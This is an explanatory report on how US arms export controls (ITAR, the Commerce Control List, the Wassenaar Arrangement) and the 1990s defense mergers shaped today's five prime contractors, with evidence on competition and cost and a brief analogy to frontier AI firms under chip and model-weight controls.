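# Defense consolidation and export controls: whether they favor large contractors, and what that suggests about frontier AI firms

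## What are prime contractors and arms export controls?

A prime contractor is a company that contracts directly with a government for a whole system, such as a fighter aircraft or a submarine, and hires other companies to supply much of what goes into it. Five primes dominate major weapons production in the United States: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Arms export controls are the laws under which a government decides which weapons, parts and technical information may leave the country, and who may receive them. Every American company that sells military goods abroad has to obey them, including companies that make only small parts.

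A common argument holds that export controls and industry concentration reinforced each other, leaving a few large firms with privileged access to foreign buyers and influence over the rules. Some now extend the argument to frontier AI firms, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, as governments restrict advanced chips and consider restricting the models themselves.

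### A market with one buyer

The American defense industry effectively has a single customer, the federal government. Economists call such a market a monopsony. Foreign governments also buy American weapons, but Washington regulates those sales, so the White House's *Strengthening the United States' Defense Industrial Base* (2026) treats the federal government as the only source of demand in practice. A firm that develops a weapon the Pentagon does not want may have no other buyer. The Pentagon's unclassified contracts reached a record $521 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026).

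The five primes take roughly a third of this money. Nicastro (2024), in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a background study for Congress, put their share at 30.3% of contract spending in fiscal 2022. At least one of them was a prime contractor on 58 of the 78 major weapon systems in the Pentagon's budget documents for fiscal 2024. Hartung and Semler, in *Profits of War*, added up five years of contracts and arrived at $771 billion for the group. Lockheed Martin is well ahead of the rest on both counts, which come from different datasets:

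| Company | Fiscal 2022 (Nicastro) | Five-year total (Hartung and Semler) |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $44.5 billion | $313 billion |
| RTX | $25.4 billion | $145 billion |
| General Dynamics | $21.5 billion | $116 billion |
| Boeing | $14.2 billion | $115 billion |
| Northrop Grumman | $12.8 billion | $81 billion |

There were 51 aerospace and defense primes before the mergers of the 1990s. A senior Pentagon official had told executives at a dinner in 1993 to expect those mergers. Some weapons now have fewer than five suppliers. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) listed three American suppliers of tactical missiles, two of surface ships and one of tracked combat vehicles.

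The primes form Tier 1 of the supply chain, subcontractors form Tier 2, and makers of parts and materials form Tier 3. Nicastro cites a trade association's count of 59,678 companies and 1.1 million workers in 2021. Most of the companies are small. Small businesses made up 73% of the firms that dealt directly with the Pentagon in fiscal 2021, yet in the decade to 2020 they usually received only $50 billion to $80 billion a year in contracts. The White House notes that firms further down the chain also tend to have worse payment terms and cash flow than the primes. Some do not know which weapon their product ends up in. The Commerce Department built its space industry survey for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) around products, because many respondents, particularly in the lower tiers, could not name the government programs they worked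 on.

### Two sets of rules, two lists

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 is the basis for U.S. controls on weapons exports. Its central section, *Control of arms exports and imports* in the U.S. Code, authorizes the president to control the export of "defense articles and defense services", decide which items count as such, and issue regulations. According to Richard Weitz's 2015 study for the U.S. Army War College, President Gerald Ford delegated this authority to the State Department by executive order in 1977. The regulations are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the list of items they cover is the US Munitions List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers both.

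Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an item can be on the Munitions List in two ways. Either an entry in one of the list's categories names it, or it meets a catch-all entry for things "specially designed" for a listed purpose. The catch-all brings in small parts. Selling to a peaceful customer does not necessarily take an item off the list, because under the Code its intended use after export does not by itself determine whether it is listed. Weitz gives the example of the M1A1 Abrams tank's brakes, which were on the list although fire trucks had identical brakes that anyone could export.

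ITAR also covers technical data and services, so emailing a drawing abroad can be an export. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule that took effect in September 2025, removed some items from the list and added others. The Act directs officials considering a license to ask whether the export would feed an arms race, help develop weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism or make conflict more likely, but not whether it would benefit the exporter commercially.

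The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls most other sensitive goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and their list, the Commerce Control List. The EAR are best known for covering dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, but they also cover purely commercial goods and less sensitive military ones. Each entry on the list has an alphanumeric code that shows which of ten categories and five product groups it belongs to. Whether an item needs a license depends partly on its destination country. The regulations used to have a shaky legal basis, the Export Administration Act of 1979, which presidents kept in effect year by year under emergency powers (Gansler and Lucyshyn, 2013, *Rethinking Import and Export Controls for Defense-Related Goods*). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has since replaced that act.

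Where the two lists might overlap, the Munitions List takes precedence. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Control List Order of Review*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that an item described on the Munitions List is subject to ITAR and that exporters need not look further. The boundary between the lists has moved more than once. The Clinton administration moved satellite technology to the Commerce Department's looser rules, Congress put satellites back under ITAR in 1999, and the Obama administration later began returning many space items to Commerce.

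### From drawing to shipment

Suppose a machine shop with forty employees makes hydraulic valves for a military aircraft, and a company in Poland wants to buy twenty.

The shop first has to classify the valve. It reads the Munitions List, finds the category for aircraft, and looks for an entry that names the valve. If there is none, it works through the "specially designed" test and its exclusions. If it still can't classify the valve, it may ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. The rule on *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the department to give a preliminary response within 10 working days, after consulting other agencies where needed. There is no deadline for a final answer, but after 45 days the applicant may ask in writing for faster handling. An appeal should be decided within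 30 days. The shop can do all of this before it registers with anyone.

If the valve is on the Munitions List, the shop must register with the State Department, and it probably should have done so before the Polish company called. The *Registration* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations applies to anyone who makes a defense article in the United States, even once and even if they never export.

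Fees went up on January 9, 2025, for the first time since 2008. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains, the annual amount depends on how many licenses and other approvals a company obtained in the previous year:

- New registrants, and those renewing with no approvals, pay $3,000, up from $2,250. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) confirms that firms that do not export pay this base fee.
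- Companies with one to five approvals pay $4,000.
- Companies with more than five pay $4,000 plus $1,100 for each approval beyond the fifth. A firm with 100 approvals would therefore owe $108,500.

The base fee was still $3,000 in the text of *Registration fees* in the Code of Federal Regulations as of February 2026.

Even after registering, the shop needs a license for the sale unless an exemption applies. The State Department (2024) counted about 14,500 registrants. In fiscal 2022, it received about 22,500 license applications and authorized exports worth $153.7 billion. The wait depends heavily on what the shop is selling and to whom. Gansler and Lucyshyn wrote in 2013 that approval often took several months, and that even approaching a foreign firm without a license could be illegal.

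Some destinations now get quicker treatment. A newer exemption covers much defense trade within AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but it does not help a company selling to other countries, such as Poland. The State Department also expedites certain applications, though the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that this applies only to exports from the United States, not to later transfers between foreign parties.

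If the valve had fallen under the Commerce Control List instead, the shop would have checked its code against the destination and, if necessary, applied to the Commerce Department for a license. Other agencies may review that application. In the process Gansler and Lucyshyn describe, a reviewing agency has 10 days to ask for more information and 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and Commerce treats silence as no objection.

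Once it has the license, the shop files the shipment details electronically with US customs authorities and sends the valves. Licenses apply to individual items, so a single purchase order can include some goods that need a license and some that do not. After the valves reach Poland, the buyer still needs American permission to transfer them to another country. Violating the Act can lead to criminal penalties.

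### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Other exporting countries have their own control lists, many of which draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on shared lists of arms and dual-use items. It succeeded COCOM, the committee through which Western allies had kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. The 17 COCOM members began negotiating a successor in 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia, once a target of COCOM's controls, became a member of the Arrangement.

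Members decide on the lists by consensus. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes export control regimes as politically but not legally binding, and each state applies the lists through its own law. Each state also makes its own licensing decisions, so one member may refuse a sale that another would approve, and no member can veto another's sale. In the United States, a Wassenaar decision on dual-use goods takes effect only once the Commerce Department writes it into the Commerce Control List, which can take months. In August 2022, Commerce added four of the technologies agreed in December 2021 and left the remaining changes to a later rule, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Finalizes Wassenaar Implementation*.

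Because decisions require consensus, Russia, like every other member, can block a change to the lists. Some work on the lists continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Members met in Vienna later that year, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported progress on the control lists. The United States put decisions from that meeting into force in October 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023).

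Still, the process is slow, and many members have stopped relying on it alone. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the long delays to the need for unanimity, the single plenary meeting each year and the lack of any way to expel Russia. Adding a new technology can take up to three years. Russia has also held up Montenegro's admission, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*. Governments have responded to the delays by adopting similar controls nationally, without waiting for Russia's consent. France, for example, imposed its own controls on quantum technology in February 2024. An exporter of advanced technology therefore has to watch a growing number of national measures alongside the common list.

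### The argument as five claims

The argument about contractors and AI firms combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. For instance, export controls might burden small firms without ever having helped a prime contractor win a foreign customer.

1. Export controls helped to produce the primes. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a research group that wants Congress to abolish ITAR, comes close to this view in *An Analysis of the Impacts of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016). It argues that defense companies organize themselves around compliance, and that this keeps newer firms from entering the market on equal terms. Its complaint concerns entry; the claim here goes further and makes the controls a cause of consolidation.
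2. Controls burden small firms more than large ones. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies states this directly. It calls the process burdensome for large companies and "almost impossible" for smaller ones, which cannot afford the specialists that compliance requires.
3. Primes get easier access to foreign buyers. The reasoning is that if small firms struggle with licensing, foreign orders will go to companies that do not. The five primes sell abroad both through the US government, in Foreign Military Sales, and directly to foreign customers under license, as Nicastro notes.
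4. Primes shape the control lists. This applies an old worry to a particular set of rules. President Dwight Eisenhower warned in 1961 of the "unwarranted influence" of a military-industrial complex, and in 1981 Gordon Adams described defense contracting as an "iron triangle" of industry, the Pentagon and Congress. The economist's term is regulatory capture: firms shape the rules that govern them, to their own benefit and at the public's cost.
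5. Frontier AI firms could do the same. Here the claim is an analogy. Restrictions on advanced chips, or on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run it), would play the part of ITAR, and the few companies able to comply would gain the customers and the influence that the argument attributes to the primes.

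## Why did the number of prime contractors fall, and did the government cause it?

Most of the prime contractors that disappeared in the 1990s merged with a rival or sold their defense divisions to one. At the time, the Pentagon was cutting its purchases, its leaders were urging companies to combine, and a merger boom was under way across the American economy. Researchers still disagree about how much each of these contributed. According to the first of the five claims, export controls are also a cause of consolidation, but researchers rarely mention them in this debate, and the timing of the mergers gives little reason to think they should.

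### The dinner and the subsidy

In 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's first secretary of defense, invited 20 to 25 heads of defense companies to dinner at the Pentagon. Procurement spending had been falling since 1985, and by 1996 it would be down about two-thirds in real terms. After the meal Aspin's deputy, William Perry, showed the guests a chart of how many suppliers the department could afford to keep for each of 16 types of equipment. Norman Augustine, then head of Martin Marietta, recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* that the number was one for seven types and two for another six. He told a reporter the next day that the dinner had been a "last supper", and the name stuck.

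Perry urged the companies to consolidate but let them choose their own partners. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998), he later said that he expected some firms to go out of business and that "we will stand by and watch it happen."

The Pentagon agreed to help pay for the restructuring that followed some mergers. Under many defense contracts, the price depends on the contractor's costs, so the government had always paid its share when a single company closed a plant or laid off workers to save money. But it would not pay such costs on contracts that had passed from one company to another in a merger. Cooper (1997) told a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Industry Restructuring* that this restriction was meant to keep a contract from costing more merely because it had changed hands. On July 21, 1993, John Deutch, the under secretary for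 acquisition, dropped the restriction for mergers whose projected savings exceeded their costs, a policy critics called "payoffs for layoffs".

The companies had asked for the policy. Korb (1996), a former Pentagon official who attacks the policy in *Merger Mania*, writes that the chief executives of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes pressed Perry for it. The previous administration had refused a $112 million request from Hughes. Deutch regarded his memo as a clarification and did not announce it. Congress found out by accident nine months later, and then required a senior official to certify the expected savings before any payment. For mergers after September 1996, Congress generally required savings of at least twice the costs.

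The payments turned out to be modest. Korb reported that Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reported in *Defense Industry* (1998) that by the end of 1997 the Pentagon had paid $49.7 million for that merger and $314.7 million for the seven mergers GAO reviewed. More was due, since companies could recover their costs over five years, but the Pentagon projected only $856 million for all seven. Much of this would have been payable anyway. Cooper reported that auditors traced just $18 million of the first $179 million to the 1993 change. Sums this small are unlikely to have decided whether a multibillion-dollar merger went ahead, though executives could see from them that the Pentagon favored consolidation.

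### The mergers, 1992 to 1998

| Year | Deal |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Hughes buys General Dynamics' missile business |
| 1993 | Martin Marietta buys General Electric's aerospace business; Lockheed buys General Dynamics' aircraft division |
| 1994 | Northrop buys Grumman |
| 1995 | Lockheed and Martin Marietta complete their merger |
| 1996 | Northrop Grumman buys Westinghouse's defense electronics business; Lockheed Martin buys most of Loral; Boeing buys Rockwell's aerospace and defense units |
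| 1997 | Boeing merges with McDonnell Douglas; Raytheon buys the defense businesses of Texas Instruments and Hughes |
| 1998 | Lockheed Martin gives up its bid for Northrop Grumman |

Some companies sold businesses, while others bought rivals or merged with them. General Dynamics, one of today's five primes, sold its missile business to Hughes, its aircraft business to Lockheed and its space division to Martin Marietta in the early 1990s. By Korb's account, its share price rose 550% in five years. Northrop had to outbid Martin Marietta for Grumman and paid nearly 40% above the market price. McDonnell Douglas lost the competition for the next generation of fighters in 1996 and agreed that December to merge with Boeing in a $14 billion deal.

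Regulators mostly let these deals through. The Justice Department challenged both of Raytheon's 1997 purchases but accepted them once the companies agreed to sell certain divisions (Hensel 2007, *An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation*).

In July 1997, Lockheed Martin announced that it would buy Northrop Grumman for about $11 billion. The combined company would have received 28% of the Pentagon's procurement and research budgets. On March 23, 1998, the Justice Department sued to stop the deal, with the Pentagon's support. *The End of Merger Mania* (Kitfield 1998) reports that the department's brief warned of "unprecedented vertical and horizontal concentration". The concentration was horizontal because the two firms competed directly, for example in electronic warfare. It was also vertical, since a company that builds both aircraft and their electronics can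 choose itself as supplier, leaving independent subcontractors with nobody to sell to. Lockheed Martin withdrew on July 16, before the case came to trial.

Augustine complained that new officials had changed the policy without telling the industry. William Cohen, by then secretary of defense, denied that it had changed, saying the country had started with many defense companies and was now down to "three or so major ones". Korb complained that the government had waited too long and should have used the same criteria to stop the Boeing and Raytheon deals a year earlier.

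### What "51 to 5" counts

The Pentagon's count of 51 primes before the mergers goes back at least to the 1998 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which counted something narrower. The article found that five large aerospace and electronics firms of 1998 were made up of what had been 51 separate companies 14 years earlier. That count leaves out newcomers and companies that closed or left the business without joining one of the five. Some of the 51 were major subcontractors. The five also differ slightly from today's five, because they include Litton, an electronics and shipbuilding company, and omit General Dynamics.

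Other counts use different dates and definitions:

- Hunter, Sanders and Huitink (2018), in *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies Within Industrial Sectors*, give a fall from 50 major prime contractors to six between 1993 and 2000.
- The version that starts at 20 refers to firms that regularly competed for contracts. Two Booz Allen Hamilton executives, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *Defense Industry Consolidation in the USA*, wrote that 20 or more primes competed for most defense contracts in the 1980s.
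- Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry* (2005) starts in 1980 with about 75 major aerospace-related companies and ends in 2001 with five.

Counts of prime contractors end at five or six, depending on which contractors the author considers very large rather than just large. Litton, for example, was still independent in 2000, and Northrop Grumman bought it in 2001.

Counts for particular weapons are more informative. Hensel uses GAO data to show that between 1990 and 1998 the number of prime contractors fell from 13 to four in tactical missiles, from eight to three in fixed-wing aircraft and from four to three in helicopters. The number did not fall in two of the 12 markets that the Pentagon considered important.

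The four largest firms' share of Pentagon contract money rose from 18.5% in 1990 to 28.1% in 1999, according to contract records analyzed in *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry and Implications for Defense Acquisitions* (Greenfield and Brady, 2008). The top 100 firms' share fell over much of the same decade. Concentration therefore rose only at the very top, while the rest of the top 100 lost share. The records cover only prime contracts, so they exclude what the large firms earned as each other's subcontractors.

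### Did the Pentagon cause the mergers?

Many accounts credit or blame the Pentagon. Aviation Week's *From The Archives*, for instance, says Perry's push triggered the wave of consolidation. The timing lends this some support, since GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) counted four large deals in the 16 months to December 1993 and five more in the first seven months of 1994.

Perry also seems to have helped with antitrust regulators. When they were holding up Martin Marietta's purchase of General Electric's aerospace business, Augustine told Perry that if he wanted the industry to consolidate, he had better get the rest of the government to support it. By Augustine's account, the regulators became cooperative afterwards. But Martin Marietta had announced the purchase in November 1992, before Clinton took office, so in this case, at least, the Pentagon was helping a merger that it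 had not prompted.

*The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) makes the fullest case against the usual story. Mullins, a former adviser to a deputy secretary of defense, accepts that the policy may have sped up the mergers and spared some of them an antitrust challenge they deserved, but she denies that the industry would have stayed as it was without the dinner. A year before the dinner, Perry's predecessors were already giving a similar message. Donald Yockey, the under secretary for acquisition, told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable and that the department would not pick the survivors.

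Mullins traces the trouble to the 1980s. As foreign competition and recession cut civilian orders, manufacturers came to depend on President Reagan's military buildup. The military's share of American aircraft output rose from 43% in 1977 to 66% in 1985. Takeover attempts left Lockheed and Martin Marietta with more debt. Mullins also cites a 1989 estimate that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, while the defense budget was mostly growing.

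These departures show that the industry was fragile before the Cold War ended, but they are weaker evidence about the prime contractors. The largest firms' share of contracts was not rising, as it should have been if the 1980s had already set off consolidation among them. Greenfield and Brady put the top four's average share for the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s at 17.7%, only slightly below the 1990 figure.

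For the 1990s, Mullins relies on two sets of statistical studies. Hensel compared annual defense mergers from 1992 to 2004 with Pentagon spending and with mergers in the rest of the economy. Correlations range from −1, when two series move in exactly opposite directions, to 1, when they rise and fall exactly together.

| Defense mergers compared with | By number of deals | By dollar value |
|---|---|---|
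| Mergers in the rest of the economy | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Pentagon procurement in the previous year | −0.61 | −0.39 |

Hensel concludes that the general merger boom mattered much more than the end of the Cold War. The gap between the two explanations is wide when measured by the value of deals, but it nearly disappears when measured by their number.

The value figures are also less reliable than the deal counts. Greenfield and Brady, who used the same data provider, found no reported value for just over half of the aerospace and defense deals between 1992 and 2006. The counts have a different weakness, because they give a small purchase the same weight as the creation of Lockheed Martin. By that measure, defense mergers fell in 1993, 1994 and 1995, which doesn't match how participants remember those years. The study also cannot compare the periods before and after the dinner, because it has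 only 13 annual observations, starting in 1992.

Greenfield and Brady had a longer series, from 1962 to 2006, and estimated an equation of this form:

share(t) = b₀ + b₁ × share(t−1) + b₂ × budget(t−1) + b₃ × policy(t) + b₄ × mergers(t) + b₅ × trend(t)

Here share(t) is the top four firms' share of Pentagon contracts in year t, budget is the defense budget adjusted for inflation, and mergers is the number of mergers in the whole economy. Policy equals 1 from 1993 to 1997, when the Pentagon was encouraging consolidation, and 0 otherwise. If that encouragement raised the top four's share beyond what budgets and the general merger boom explain, b₃ should be clearly above zero.

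The policy variable was not statistically significant. With it removed, the budget and economy-wide mergers each had a weakly significant effect in the expected direction. A $50 billion budget cut was associated with a rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the top four firms' share the next year, and 1,000 extra mergers in the economy with a rise of about 0.25 points. Both are small compared with the increase of nearly ten points in the 1990s, even allowing for effects that build up over several years.

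The policy may still have had an effect. The estimate for b₃ was positive, at about 0.8 percentage points a year, with a margin of error wide enough to include both zero and a substantial effect. The variable switches on once and off once, so it cannot separate the Pentagon's encouragement from anything else peculiar to those five years. Greenfield and Brady warn against treating a statistical predictor as a cause, and they conclude that wider economic forces were at least as important as Pentagon budgets and policy.

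Brady and Greenfield returned to the question in *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s* (2010). They looked for structural breaks, which are dates when a series of figures starts to behave differently. They found breaks in the defense data in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s, roughly in line with changes in the wider economy, and judged that economy-wide factors had driven consolidation largely independently of Pentagon policy. This fits Mullins's account of the 1980s. But the date of a break does not by itself identify the cause, and some of the breaks fell in the same years as the policy.

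Greenfield and Brady point out that earlier budget cuts had not led to dramatic consolidation, so falling budgets alone cannot explain the 1990s. But comparing the 1990s with those earlier cuts doesn't show whether the government caused the consolidation, because more than one thing had changed. Mergers were booming across the economy. The Los Angeles Times' *Feds Taking a Harder Look at Mega-Mergers* reported that deals between American companies doubled from 4,950 in 1992 to 9,992 in 1997. The Pentagon's attitude toward mergers had also changed. Korb notes that after the Vietnam War it had turned down General Dynamics' request to reimburse merger costs. Hunter and colleagues still described the cause as an open question in 2018.

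On this evidence, the dinner and the subsidy were probably not decisive, because large deals had begun before either of them and executives could see for themselves that the budget was falling. The government had more influence by cutting its orders as the main customer, and through its power to block mergers. In 1998, the government's opposition led Lockheed Martin to drop its plan to buy Northrop Grumman. If the government had taken the same view of mergers in 1996, there might well be more than five primes today.

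### Did export controls play a part?

Neither Hensel nor Greenfield and Brady included export controls in their calculations, so neither study rules them out as a cause. The timing, however, is evidence against that explanation. ITAR's legal basis dates from 1976, but the top four contractors' share of the market barely moved for most of the next two decades, so ITAR does not easily explain a sudden change after 17 years. The Wassenaar Arrangement came in December 1995, too late to explain the mergers that formed Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin.

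The differences between types of weapons don't show that ITAR caused the decline either. ITAR applied to both missiles and helicopters, yet the number of missile makers fell by more than two-thirds and the number of helicopter makers by a quarter.

Export controls might have contributed indirectly, by preventing companies from replacing lost Pentagon orders with foreign ones. Any such effect cannot have been very strong, because foreign sales were booming. Korb put American arms sales abroad at $266 billion between 1990 and 1996, not far below the $300 billion he gives for the Pentagon's purchases.

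Security rules are a better candidate, because they affected who could merge with whom. Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's acquisition chief in 1998, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a foreign company could take a stake in an American contractor doing sensitive work only through a separate unit, and would not receive the technology. This made European partners less attractive and may have steered American firms toward one another. That would help explain which companies merged with each other, but not why so many wanted to merge.

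European defense companies also consolidated, but under different export rules from those in the United States. In November 1999, British Aerospace merged with Marconi Electronic Systems to form BAE Systems. In July 2000, the main aerospace companies of France, Germany and Spain combined as EADS, now Airbus. Each European government licensed its own exports, and the code of conduct that European Union members adopted in 1998 was not legally binding. But Europe, like the United States, had shrinking defense budgets and governments that favored mergers. Charles Masefield, a British defense official, said in 1998 that several European leaders had recently delivered their own "Last Supper" message, warning contractors to consolidate or be outclassed by the new American giants.

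So large defense mergers did not require ITAR, but the comparison cannot show more than that. European countries had arms export controls too, and Britain, France, Germany and Spain all belonged to Wassenaar, so Europe is not a case of consolidation without controls. The European mergers were also partly a response to the American ones, so the two were not independent.

Export controls may have done little to make the primes merge, but they could still help keep the number of large contractors low if the cost of compliance discourages new companies from replacing those that disappeared. This weaker version of the claim is the closest to the Potomac Institute's complaint about entry.

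## What did the mergers do to competition, cost and new entrants?

The mergers made Pentagon contracting less competitive in the markets where the merging companies had overlapped most. Economists have not found that the Pentagon paid more as a result, though they can measure costs far less well than competition. A few newcomers have since won important contracts over the primes, mainly for rocket launches, software and drones, but the primes' overall share was about as high in fiscal 2022 as the top five's had been in 2000.

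### Comparing 97 markets

*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) gives the most detailed account of the mergers' effects. It analyzes 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions from fiscal 1985 to 2001, covering nearly all unclassified prime contracts worth $25,000 or more. The five largest contractors' share of contract spending held roughly steady until 1993 and then climbed quickly. It was 21.7% in 1990 and 31.3% in 2000.

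Simply comparing concentrated and unconcentrated markets could be misleading, because concentration and uncompetitive awards can rise together without any mergers. If one company finds a much cheaper way to build something, it will win more of the market, and contracting officers may stop asking other companies to bid.

Carril and Duggan got around this by comparing markets, since a merger affects some much more than others. They sorted the Pentagon's purchases into 97 categories of goods and services, such as guided missiles, and treated each category as a market. They studied four of the largest mergers of the 1990s, including Lockheed's with Martin Marietta. For each merger, they used the companies' market shares in the previous three years to predict how much concentration would rise in each market. They checked whether contracting changed more where the predicted rise was larger.

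Their measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. With shares in percentage points, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. When two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Two firms with 10% each therefore add 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points. If one of the firms is barely present in a market, the merger adds almost nothing there, however large the other firm is. The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta had very different effects in these three markets:

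| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Predicted rise | Actual rise, following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | about 210 points | about 400 points |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | about 190 points | about 300 points |
| Weapons | 0.02% | 20.68% | about 1 point | about 60 points |

Carril and Duggan estimate that a 200-point rise increased the share of money that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after receiving only one bid, by about 7 percentage points. The average share was 42%, so this is an increase of roughly a sixth. The same rise moved about 5 points of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee on top. Cost-plus contracts made up only about 15% of spending in the average market, so their share grew by about a third. The study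 puts the index on a scale from 0 to 1, where 200 points is 0.02, and the arithmetic is:

- Uncompetitive awards: 0.02 × 3.41 = 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points
- Cost-plus contracts: 0.02 × 2.56 = 0.051, or 5.1 percentage points

The shift to cost-plus contracts matters because a contractor keeps whatever it saves under a fixed-price contract, while the government bears most of the risk of an overrun under a cost-plus one.

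Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a 95% range of about 2 to 12 points for uncompetitive awards and 1 to 10 points for cost-plus contracts. The cost-plus result is also less robust, because it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance once the calculation allows goods, services and research to follow separate trends.

Companies might also merge because they expect competition in their markets to fade. Carril and Duggan checked for this using Lockheed Martin's failed bid for Northrop Grumman. If fading competition explained the results, uncompetitive awards should have risen in the markets where the two companies overlapped even though the deal never went through, but they did not. The government may have opposed that deal because it was unusual, so the economists also repeated the analysis with randomly generated mergers between top contractors.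 About 4% of these hypothetical mergers produced a result for competition as strong as the real one, and about 8% did so for cost-plus contracts.

The study found that the mergers left the affected markets less competitive than they would otherwise have been. It compares markets with one another, so it does not show that competition fell across the Pentagon as a whole. The share of contract actions that were competitive rose from 70.5% in 1990 to 77.4% in 2000.

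### Did the Pentagon pay more?

Less competition and more cost-plus contracting would normally lead one to expect higher costs. Carril and Duggan looked for an increase in three places:

- **Total spending.** Spending fell in the markets where mergers raised concentration, relative to the others. Their estimate implies about 9% less spending for a 200-point rise.
- **Changes to contracts.** Contracting officers modified contracts less often in the affected markets and, less certainly, terminated fewer of them. Renegotiation is expensive, so this points to lower costs, if anything.
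- **Major weapons.** The study followed 194 large programs, 118 of them run by companies that merged. After the mergers, the estimated total cost of those programs rose by 1% to 2% relative to the rest, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

None of these is a direct measure of price. The contract records leave out quantities, so lower spending could mean the Pentagon paid less for the same goods or bought fewer of them. One measure in the weapons data, annual cost growth, does adjust for quantity. It was about 2 percentage points lower for the merged companies, but again the difference was not significant.

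The weapons comparison could also miss a sizable increase. With full controls, the 95% range for total cost runs from about 9% lower to 13% higher, so an extra $1 billion on a $10 billion program would be consistent with the results. If mergers allowed the remaining rivals to charge more too, comparing the two groups would hide the effect, although Carril and Duggan saw no large increase in either group. They also could not measure quality, and a contractor facing less competition might keep its price the same but do less testing.

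Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation for why they found no price rise is the government's power as a buyer. Lockheed Martin gets about 70% of its revenue from the US government, and a company that overcharges on one program risks losing the next. They infer this explanation from their results and do not test it directly. They also concede that mergers may have cut the companies' costs, which would offset any increase in profit margins.

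GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1998) reviewed seven defense business combinations and found that restructuring had reduced operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. The Pentagon expected to save $3.3 billion in all. But neither GAO nor the Pentagon could generally separate restructuring's effect on contract prices from other influences, such as changes in the quantities ordered. Cooper had the same difficulty a year earlier, when the Pentagon reported saving $1.93 for every dollar of restructuring costs it had paid.

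The Pentagon was also slow to claim its share of the savings. A companion review, GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring*, found that savings took an average of 21 months from the announcement of a merger to show up in contractors' overhead rates. In the meantime, the Pentagon signed more than 600 fixed-price contracts and modifications worth about $3.9 billion. Its auditors had repeatedly recommended clauses that would let it reopen the price once savings appeared, but contracting officers rarely included them, despite the Pentagon's great power over its suppliers.

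Two more cases count against a strong version of the buyer-power explanation. *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* (Clark 2022), a Heritage Foundation paper, describes how TransDigm charged the Pentagon prices for aircraft parts that were orders of magnitude above the cost of the materials. TransDigm had broken no law, and the Pentagon could not force it to refund the money. Part of the problem was that the Pentagon bought only a few parts at a time. In the other case, the Army reopened a truck contract to competition in 2009. Oshkosh won with a bid reportedly 33% below the previous price, and the existing supplier, BAE Systems, also offered to charge less than before. If the Army's power as the main buyer had already kept the price down, a new competition should not have saved so much.

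Carril and Duggan's own results also fit the theory poorly. They suggest that consolidation may have given contractors the bargaining power to demand cost-plus terms. A buyer could concede those terms and still keep prices from rising, but that would need an explanation. The most plausible one is that the Pentagon can restrain costs on its largest programs, where it receives detailed reports and Congress pays attention, but does much worse when it needs a few spare parts from the only company that makes them.

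### What official reviews found

In April 1998, GAO found little evidence that the mergers had harmed current programs, but many of the deals were too recent to have had much effect. It suggested that the Pentagon could preserve competition by inviting different solutions to the same military problem, such as a missile and an aircraft. It also warned that the Pentagon knew too little about the lower tiers of the supply chain to anticipate problems there.

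The Department of Defense reported in 2022 that the number of tactical missile makers had fallen to three by 1998 and was still three in 2020, and that the same was true of fixed-wing aircraft makers. GAO had counted a fourth missile maker in 1998, Northrop Grumman. The number of surface ship builders fell the most after 1998, from five to two.

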